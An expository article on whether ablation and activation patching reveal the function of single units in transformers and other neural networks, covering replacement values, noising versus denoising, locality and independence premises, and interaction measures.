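# Whether Ablation and Activation Patching Reveal What a Single Unit Does in a Densely Coupled Neural Network

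## What ablation and activation patching do and measure

Ablation and activation patching are experimental techniques for finding out what the parts of an artificial neural network do. In ablation, a researcher overwrites the output of one part with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. In activation patching, the researcher overwrites that output with the same part's value from a run on a different input. Both are standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand.

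The reasoning behind ablation and activation patching resembles that of lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain and look for the ability that suffers. Artificial networks are much easier to study this way because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, the experimenter knows the causal structure down to every parameter, can intervene as often as needed and can read every internal value at once. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, so researchers alter a part of the network and hope that the change they measure will reveal its function. That inference is least secure when the part's effect depends on many others, and judging it requires knowing exactly what the experiments measure.

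### Units, the residual stream and the measured output

Most recent experiments of this kind use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron uses a nonlinear function to compute a single number, its activation, from the incoming vector. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the MLP's output.

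Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their widely used account of transformers around the resulting running sum, the residual stream. At one token position, with z for the stream and l for the layer number, the update is

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + attnₗ + mlpₗ

After the last layer, the stream therefore equals the starting vector plus the contributions of every head and neuron. A final step rescales this sum and converts it into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalising the logits gives each token's probability of coming next.

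This design complicates the study of any part in isolation. Each head or neuron receives the accumulated output of all earlier layers, and the stream also carries information around it, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) stresses. When an experimenter alters a head or neuron, later layers combine what came through it with what went around it.

A *unit* is anything that an experimenter overwrites as one thing, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer. A *circuit* is a set of units and connections to which researchers attribute one behaviour. Much of this work has used the language model GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and about 117 million parameters.

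An experiment also needs a metric. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it for two reasons. First, a unit that raises both names' logits equally does not change the difference. Second, the logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so a unit that adds a fixed amount to the stream gets about the same credit whatever the other units contribute. Probabilities lack this property. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

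A logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit, so an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can shrink that gap and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Ablating and patching, step by step

An ablation requires two runs of the model on the same prompt. In the first, the experimenter records the output of the intact model. In the second, the experimenter replaces the chosen unit's output, and all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. The *single-unit effect* is the second run's output minus the first's, typically averaged over many prompts.

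The common kinds of ablation differ only in what replaces the unit's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt chosen at random. A single random draw can be unrepresentative, so experimenters repeat the procedure. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found substantial variation between draws.

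A unit's output is its average over the reference set plus a deviation specific to the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, uses this decomposition to distinguish zero ablation, which removes both terms, from mean ablation, which removes only the deviation. If a head contributes the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation will show no effect, while zero ablation may show a large one. Whether that head "matters" depends on whether a constant contribution counts as part of its function.

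Activation patching uses two prompts, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one unit with its saved value, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each unit shows where the model handles the difference between the two landmarks. Units that respond only to the text being English, or to a place name being due next, have the same activations on both prompts, so patching them does not change the output. Patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify the units that represent the language.

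The choice of the second prompt thus determines what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the second IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than producing the right name.

By convention the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour is the clean prompt, and the one that lacks or reverses it is the corrupted prompt. Patching can go either way:

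- *Noising* puts corrupted activity into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the unit's clean value was necessary for it in that run.
- *Denoising* puts clean activity into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the unit's clean value was enough to restore it.

Denoising a late unit can restore an entire behaviour because the unit's saved value was computed from clean upstream activations. In a made-up circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an early head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the prediction. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks the word "Peace". Noising the head, the neuron or either input word disrupts the prediction.

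### Total, direct and indirect effects

The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal reasoning, gives these interventions a compact notation. Write Y(x) for the measured output on prompt x, and U(x) for the value a unit U naturally takes there. Then Y(x | do(U = u′)) is the output on the same prompt when the experimenter forces U to the value u′, whatever its inputs would have made it. Zero ablation is do(U = 0), and patching from a prompt x′ is do(U = U(x′)). In the definitions of McGrath and colleagues, the *total effect* of the change is

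TE = Y(x | do(U = u′)) − Y(x)

with every later unit free to respond. This is the quantity that an ordinary ablation or patch measures. The *direct effect* holds the other units, here written R, at the values they had in the intact run:

DE = Y(x | do(U = u′, R = R(x))) − Y(x)

The *indirect effect* is the change in the output when U keeps its natural value and the other units take the values they have when U is ablated. It measures only the influence of U that reaches the output through those units.

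Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference through its own contribution to the residual stream, and its output also causes a later neuron to add 1. Zeroing the head changes the logit difference by −4, with a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of −1. If the head's output instead causes the neuron to subtract 1, zeroing the head also removes that subtraction, so the direct effect is still −3 but the total effect is only −2. An experimenter who looked only at total effects would conclude that the head was less important in the second case, although its own contribution was the same.

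In a transformer, the experimenter can compute a unit's direct effect on the logits without rerunning the model. The final stream is a sum, so if the experimenter also keeps the final rescaling factor constant, the unit's contribution passes linearly to the logits. A unit at an earlier token position has no direct effect in this sense, because it can influence the later position only through an attention head.

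This literature also uses "indirect effect" in a second, easily confused sense. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of patching to gender bias, treats an edit to the prompt as the cause and a neuron or head as a mediator. The indirect effect is the part of the edit's influence that passes through that unit. To measure it, the experimenter uses activation patching, running the model on one version of the prompt while giving the unit its value from the other. If the unit is treated as the cause instead, the same experiment measures its total effect, because all later units respond.

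On either reading, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), Pearl proved that the total effect of moving from one state to another equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects of the original move sum to the total. In a nonlinear system, a move and its reverse can have direct effects of different sizes, and then the simple sum fails.

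### The choice of replacement value

The value of u′ still has to be chosen. Zero, the seemingly natural choice for representing a neuron's absence, can be a value the neuron never outputs. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every prompt, training has adjusted the later layers to streams in which that neuron contributes about 5. Zeroing it gives those layers an input they have never received, so if the model then fails, the failure may have little to do with lost information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation in its main experiments, notes that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats those experiments with mean ablation.

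*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) attributes the damage from ablation to deletion and spoofing. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later units were using. *Spoofing* inserts false information. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as when a head's output from a sentence about Alice is inserted while the model processes a sentence about Mary. Or it may conflict with the information from other units and produce a state that no training input ever produced. Ablation experiments are meant to measure deletion, but their results include the effects of both.

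*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) constructs a scale that helps show how far a standard replacement can land from a neutral value. The paper studies four language models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. For each pair, a unit has one activation on the true statement and one on the false. Let m be the midpoint of these two activations, and let Δ be the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement under test. Forcing the unit to a value v then corresponds to a "dose" on this scale.

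λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its normal value, 0 places it midway between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a unit has activation 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but here it produces an exaggerated "false" signal in both cases, with a dose of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one.

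Ahmad and colleagues report that task-specialised units rarely rest at zero. Mean ablation does better on average than zero ablation, since its doses centre on 0 when the reference set is balanced. On individual pairs, however, a small Δ in the denominator can inflate the dose, which reached a magnitude of 5.1 in their data. Resample ablation from a balanced pool is about equally likely to change almost nothing, if the donor is of the same class, or to swap the signal completely, if the donor is of the opposite class. The dose scale requires a task with two opposed answers, but replacement values can be arbitrary in other tasks too.

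Conclusions about whole circuits also depend on the replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from a corrupted prompt. When the test used mean ablation instead, circuits for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits have a small advantage on the band of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished and changed sign in two models. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation.

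Patching from a matched prompt gives a unit only values that it takes on real inputs, which Mueller and colleagues cite as a main argument for the method. The layer as a whole can still end up in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons, those that real inputs produce, fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from the first state into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The argument extends to every shape of natural region except a box aligned with the neurons' axes, that is, whenever the range of one neuron depends on the value of another.

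Such a departure can be harmless if the later weights are insensitive to the direction in which the state moved, because the output is then unchanged. But it can also activate a pathway that no natural input uses and still produce the answer the experimenter expected. Grant and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim, since an unnatural state may invalidate a claim about the intermediate layers without affecting one about the final output.

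Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, was an attempt to settle the choice of value on principle. They restrict attention to "total" ablations, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and ask how well the model could have done without the unit's information. The answer is to use whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X | do(U = a)), M(X))]

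Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on a random prompt X from the task, L is the loss that measures the disagreement between two predictions, and E is the average over prompts. The researchers find a* by gradient descent, starting from the unit's mean. No total ablation can do less damage than a*, because a random replacement that is independent of the prompt does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and none of those constants does less damage than a*. Like any total ablation, a* gives the model no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond this minimum must be spoofing.

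On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, that excess made up most of the loss measured by the other methods. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method with patching from a prompt with different names, which they regarded as the best earlier measure of deletion. Optimal ablation ranked the units most like this patching did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

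Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant does not eliminate spoofing, because every available value may convey something to the later layers. Which constant does the least harm also depends on the task and on how the rest of the network uses it, as well as on the unit itself.

Later work has treated optimal ablation as one option among several. Mueller and colleagues tested a simplified version in their benchmark. They used it to find circuits, then scored the gap between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small it scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.03 for patching from matched prompts. On multiple-choice questions in the model Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.11, which was better than mean ablation (0.21) but again worse than matched prompts (0.07). The benchmark scores every circuit by patching from matched prompts, which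 favours circuits found in the same way. The method also became too slow as models grew. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves optimal ablation for future work.

### Two units and two rules

A better replacement value cannot remove the difficulty shown by a minimal example. Let *a* and *b* be two units, each either on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The output is either "*a* AND *b*", which is 1 only if both units are on, or "*a* OR *b*", which is 1 if at least one is on. Off is a natural value for *a*, so spoofing does not arise.

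| Rule | Clean run | Clean run, *a* switched off | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, *a* switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* AND *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* OR *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing *a* turns off the AND output but doesn't change the OR output. In a run where both units are off, restoring *a* alone turns the OR output back on but doesn't change the AND output. Although *a* behaves identically in both rows, an experimenter who only removes units will call it essential under AND and irrelevant under OR, and one who only restores them will report the reverse.

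Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to warn that noising and denoising are not mirror images. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third rule, in which the two units' contributions sum. It proves in general that noising recovers complete AND gates but misses parts of OR gates, that denoising does the reverse, and that both recover sums. In transformers, something like AND arises when a later head depends on the output of an earlier one, and something like OR arises when several heads can do the same job. The OR case is closely related to self-repair, in which later units partly compensate when an earlier unit is ablated.

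Noising and denoising also disagree in real models, to varying degrees. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads once by noising and once by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompt pairs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names throughout. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15, so which heads appear important there depends largely on whether one uses noising or denoising.

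### Dense coupling

A network is *densely coupled* when the effect of changing one unit depends on the states of many others. The two-unit example is a small case of this, since the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. Dense coupling requires more than dense wiring. The residual stream connects nearly every unit to all later ones, which makes such dependence possible, but if the later computation only added up its inputs, each unit would have the same effect whatever the others did.

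How tightly trained networks are coupled is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters left the direct contributions of most later attention layers almost unchanged, and they described the layers as "relatively loosely coupled". Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from written programs. In 99 of them, a unit's effect did not measurably depend on what reached the output by paths that bypassed the unit. Their results for trained language models on the IOI task suggest that it does depend on those paths.

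In the two-unit case, an experimenter can try all four combinations of on and off. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of intact and ablated heads, and ablating each head alone covers only 144 of them. Even with a defensible replacement value and patching in both directions, single-unit experiments sample only a small part of what the network could do. This leaves open whether they reveal what a unit does, or only how one network performs on one set of prompts when that unit alone changes.

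## The inference from a unit's removal to its function

An ablation might show that the logit difference falls by 2 without a particular head. Researchers usually want to make a stronger claim, such as that the head copies names or that a neuron detects beds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes inferring a component's role from such results as common practice. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on what "role" or "function" means, because people use these words for claims of very different strength.

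### Four senses of "function"

In the weakest sense, a unit has a function if it makes a difference to an output. Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of interventions have made this idea precise. As Millière and Buckner put it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. If ablating a unit changes the output, the unit is therefore a cause of it, directly or through later units. The unit may still be a cause if the output doesn't change, because a different intervention, or the same ablation with the other units in different states, might change it. Under the OR rule, *a* is a cause of the output even though switching it off has no effect while *b* is on.

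A stronger claim is that the unit carries information that the network uses. Millière and Buckner, following mainstream philosophical theories, say that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can be wrong about the feature. Carrying information isn't enough. If someone throws block letters into a pond, they write, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, yet the pond doesn't represent the word. Ablation tests only for influence. Patching from a matched prompt also tests whether the unit carries information. If inserting a unit's value from the Louvre prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the value must carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the model must be using it.

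The third sense is that the unit *performs an operation within a mechanism*. In the classic account, *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argues that a part's function is the capacity we cite when explaining how the whole system does something. The heart's function is to pump when we are explaining how blood carries oxygen around the body, but to make sounds when we are explaining how a doctor detects a faulty valve with a stethoscope. Kästner and Crook use a similar idea in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), where they urge researchers to look for a network's functional organisation, which they define as the organised activities of its functionally relevant components.

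Kästner and Crook want this kind of knowledge because it helps predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this error, but it made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

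In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. To test whether a head takes part in the IOI task, an experimenter would ablate the head and check whether the answer suffers, and would also switch between prompts that require the task and prompts that don't, to check whether the head's activity changes. Ablation covers only the first half of this test. Critics, among them Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, have objected that the second half is not a separate intervention, because nobody can change what a whole does without changing some of its parts. Passing both halves would also show only that the head belongs to the mechanism, not whether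 it copies, compares, suppresses or does something else there.

The most demanding claim is that the unit performs the same operation in every context. Among philosophers, atomists hold that parts of complex systems have functions of this kind, while contextualists hold that a part's function depends on its context.

### The inference in four premises

Suppose that ablating a unit U harms some behaviour B, and a researcher concludes that U's function is to carry out B or some step of it. The argument has four premises:

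1. *Harm*: removing U harms B.
2. *Locality*: the rest of the system works as it did before.
3. *Independence*: the size of the harm does not depend on the state of other units.
4. *Interpretation*: the harm shows what U does, and not merely that U is needed.

An ordinary ablation tests only the harm premise. Locality and independence are easy to confuse, but only locality holds in the OR case. When the experimenter switches off *a*, unit *b* keeps doing exactly what it did before. Independence fails because the loss of *a* would have mattered if *b* had been off. Locality would fail if *b* had been idle and came on because *a* was gone.

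### Which behaviour the removal harms

Even the harm premise requires someone to decide what counts as B. A 2018 dispute about image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, depended on that decision. The dispute predates most ablation work on language models.

Researchers had long paid special attention to units that respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

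selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average activity for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. They then clamped units to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. (They chose zero because, in their networks, clamping units to their mean did more damage, the reverse of what Li and Janson later found in GPT-2 small.)

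If more selective units contributed more to performance, removing them should have done more harm. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network through them could mislead. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to units that respond to simpler features such as textures.

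Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment with a different B. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average across all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the larger its worst loss tended to be.

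In the examples Zhou and colleagues give, the classes most damaged by removing a unit closely matched what the unit responded to. Chance would not produce this match, although with 200 test images per class, the largest of 365 noisy measurements would look impressive by chance alone. The few classes that gained from a removal had no such relation to the unit.

The two papers agree on the measurements. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much its removal lowers overall accuracy, and they attribute the disagreement to averaging over classes. This explains their own data well but the CIFAR-10 result less well, since with ten classes the complete loss of one could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which is hard to miss. Removing selective units may have had little effect on CIFAR-10 because other units carried the same information.

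*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. To find out, they added a term to the training objective that discouraged selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) then found that selectivity does matter during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. A property of units can therefore help a network learn even if the finished network does not depend on it, and ablating the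 finished network would not reveal that earlier role.

### Whether the rest of the system works as before

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, had argued about the locality premise well before this. Their basic evidence is the dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another. They commonly inferred from a dissociation that the healthy brain has a separate component for the lost ability. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, objected that this inference rests on a "locality assumption" that the undamaged components continue to function as they did before the damage. Farah thought the assumption "probably not correct in general" and supported this view with network models of three dissociations. Each model reproduced the symptoms without the component that neuropsychologists had inferred.

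Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things while their knowledge of tools and furniture stays largely intact. If we assume locality, this suggests a separate store for living things. Farah and McClelland, in *A computational model of semantic memory impairment*, built a network with no such store. Its knowledge was divided into visual units (what a thing looks like) and functional units (what it is for), and its knowledge of living things was mostly visual. Damage to the visual units therefore hurt knowledge of living things more than knowledge of nonliving things. The damaged network also had trouble retrieving functional facts about living things, as patients do, although its functional units were intact. The functional units normally relied on activity from the visual units, and for living things too little of that activity remained.

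The other two cases follow the same pattern. After damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain, many patients are slow to notice a target on the opposite side if a cue has first drawn their attention to the same side as the damage. Locality suggests that they have lost a mechanism for disengaging attention. In Farah's alternative, the two sides of the brain compete for attention and the damaged side is too weak to win it back, so there is no separate mechanism for disengaging. Other patients cannot recognise faces when asked but show traces of recognition on indirect tests. Farah proposed that their recognition system is damaged but still works well enough for the indirect tests, rather than intact but cut off from awareness.

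These models show that a dissociation has more than one possible explanation, though they don't prove that the brain works as they do. By assuming locality, researchers had ruled out the other explanations without evidence. In each case, the assumption would lead them to add to the theory of the normal mind a component that the system might not contain.

Farah's critics mostly disputed the scope of the argument. The commentary *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) pointed out that one can drop the locality assumption without accepting Farah's whole approach, in which many units jointly represent each item. It added that many neuropsychologists had already dropped the assumption. *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (Goel, Nichelli and Grafman, 1997) found Farah's treatment too loose to evaluate but did not reject the conclusion. Foster (1997)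 connected locality with the much older debate over localization, the idea that particular mental functions are located in particular parts of the brain. The two ideas are distinct, because a function may be located in one part even though damage to that part disrupts the work of other parts.

Farah (1997), in *More interactions on the interactive brain*, blamed some of the dispute on the similarity of those two words and on the several meanings of "modularity". Farah wrote that the original claim was only that modularity does not always hold, but that readers had taken it to mean that modularity never holds. Farah still maintained that the problem was stubborn and that neither new experimental methods nor reasoning from first principles would remove it.

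Goel and colleagues' request for more rigour is easier to meet for artificial networks than for brains, because an experimenter can distinguish two meanings of "works as before". The first is that the other units keep the same *rules*, computing the same outputs from any given inputs. An ablated model meets this condition unless someone retrains it, because its weights do not change. A brain may not, because it can reorganise after an injury. The second meaning is that the other units keep the same *activity*, and this condition fails if any later unit responds to the ablation. In Farah and McClelland's network, the functional units followed the same rules after the damage but received less input, so their activity changed. An ablation study is therefore still open to Farah's objection even when the weights are frozen.

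Measuring the direct effect instead of the total effect makes locality true by construction, but it leaves out everything U does through later units, which may be its entire function.

### Whether the harm depends on other units

The independence premise had already caused problems in the debate over selective neurons. Amjad and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit ablations of Morcos and colleagues and got the same result. When they then ablated units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* concludes that redundancy between units can make single-unit ablation misleading. The harm from removing one unit depends on how many similar units remain.

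A failure of independence does not show that the unit's function varies with its surroundings. A unit can perform one fixed operation while the harm from its removal ranges from nothing to total failure. In the AND and OR examples, *a* behaves identically under both rules, and only the consequences of losing it differ. Constant harm does not imply a constant operation either, since a unit might do different things on different prompts and be equally necessary for all of them. Independence concerns the size of an effect, so an experimenter who finds that it fails still has to test separately whether the unit's operation changes.

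### From being needed to having a role

The psychologist Richard Gregory raised the best-known objection to the interpretation premise in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961). If an engineer removes a resistor from a radio, the radio may start to howl, but this doesn't show that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The remaining parts produce the howl when they operate without the resistor, so it is a fact about the damaged radio. To infer the resistor's normal role from the howl, the engineer needs to know how the circuit works, which is what removing the resistor was supposed to reveal.

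In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this kind of argument into an experiment by using neuroscientists' methods to study a system that engineers understand completely. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Other researchers had photographed the chip and built a simulation that tracks each of its 3,510 transistors. The three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

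Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. By the logic of a lesion study, these 186 transistors would include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors".

No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that any program can use. Games differ in which of these operations they use before the first frame appears, so damage to one operation may stop one game and spare the others. Jonas and Kording call their own finding "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not generalise to other games. A researcher could correctly state, with complete confidence, that removing any one of the 186 transistors stops a game, and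 still be wrong to conclude that the transistor's function is to run that game.

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on rather than removing it, which in Li and Janson's terms risks spoofing as well as deletion. Some of the 1,560 lesions that stopped every game may have done so because the stuck transistor sent a false signal to other parts of the chip. A gentler lesion would have changed the counts, but there would still be no transistor whose function is to run Donkey Kong.

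Other evidence from the chip is no more reliable on its own. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rates tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. They knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection with brightness, and they suspected that the two were correlated only because both changed from one stage of the game to the next. The switching rates still carried information about brightness, which a neuroscientist might take as a sign that the transistors encode it.

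Jonas and Kording's experiment shows that removing a part can cause selective harm even when the part is not specialised, but it does not show how often this happens in trained neural networks. A 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the game is a program stored outside it, so it would be surprising if any transistor were specialised for a game. Training, however, adjusts every unit of a network to its task and can produce specialised units. Jonas and Kording also note that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that in simple animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, losing individual neurons can markedly affect behaviour.

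Removing either the bed unit or the supposed Donkey Kong transistor impairs only one or two behaviours out of many. The case for calling the unit a bed detector is much better than the case for a Donkey Kong transistor because it also rests on evidence from outside the ablation. Zhou and colleagues looked at the images that activated the unit most and found beds in them. The classes damaged by its removal were ones in which a bed is a good clue. Nobody has a matching observation for the transistor, and anyone who traced its wires would find an operation that has nothing to do with the game's characters or objects.

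Jonas and Kording suggest making lesions more informative by isolating a single computation, for instance by having the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step, so that damage can affect only that operation. They also suggest that better theory would help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Activation patching with matched prompts partly isolates a computation, but the model still performs its other computations on the prompt.

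### Which premise supports which sense

| Premise | What it supports if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | U makes a difference to B, for the prompts, replacement value and measure used | Whether U does so under other conditions |
| Locality | The difference comes from the loss of U's output and not from changed activity elsewhere; with a matched patch, U also carries the information that the two prompts differ in | What operation produced that output |
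| Independence | U makes the same difference whatever the other units are doing | Whether U performs the same operation each time |
| Interpretation | U performs a particular operation in the mechanism for B | Whether U does so in other tasks |

Claims about mechanisms depend mostly on the interpretation premise, but removing U provides less evidence for this premise than for the others. Evidence for the interpretation premise has to come from what excites the unit, what it writes to the residual stream and which later units read its output.

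None of the premises establishes that a unit has a function in the strictest sense, which is performing the same operation in every context. A neuron with fixed weights trivially computes the same function of its inputs on every prompt, but researchers rarely mean this arithmetic when they describe a neuron's function. Descriptions such as "detects beds" or "copies the name" also include what the inputs represent and what later units do with the result. Both can change with the rest of the network's activity while the neuron's own rule stays fixed.

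## Interaction between units and how it is measured

The independence premise fails when the harm from removing one unit depends on the state of another. Researchers can measure the size of this failure by removing two units separately and then together. If the units' contributions simply add up, the harm from removing both equals the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Any difference is the interaction between the units.

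### Joint losses and single losses

Let D(M) be the output of the intact network minus its output when an experimenter removes the set of units M, so that harm counts as positive. For two units *a* and *b*, the interaction is

I(*ab*) = D(*ab*) − D(*a*) − D(*b*)

In the AND example, removing either unit alone lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Under OR, removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. If the output is the sum *a* + *b*, removing either unit alone lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

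The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

I(*ab*) = [D(*ab*) − D(*b*)] − D(*a*)

The bracket is the loss from removing *a* when *b* is already gone, and D(*a*) is the loss from removing *a* while *b* is intact. The interaction is therefore positive when *a* matters more without *b* and negative when it matters less.

An experimenter who starts from the corrupted run and restores units will get the same number with the opposite sign. Under AND, restoring either unit alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the interaction is +1. Under OR, restoring either unit alone gains 1 and restoring both also gains 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The removal and restoration calculations use the same four runs, but readers cannot interpret the sign of a published interaction without knowing which method the researchers used.

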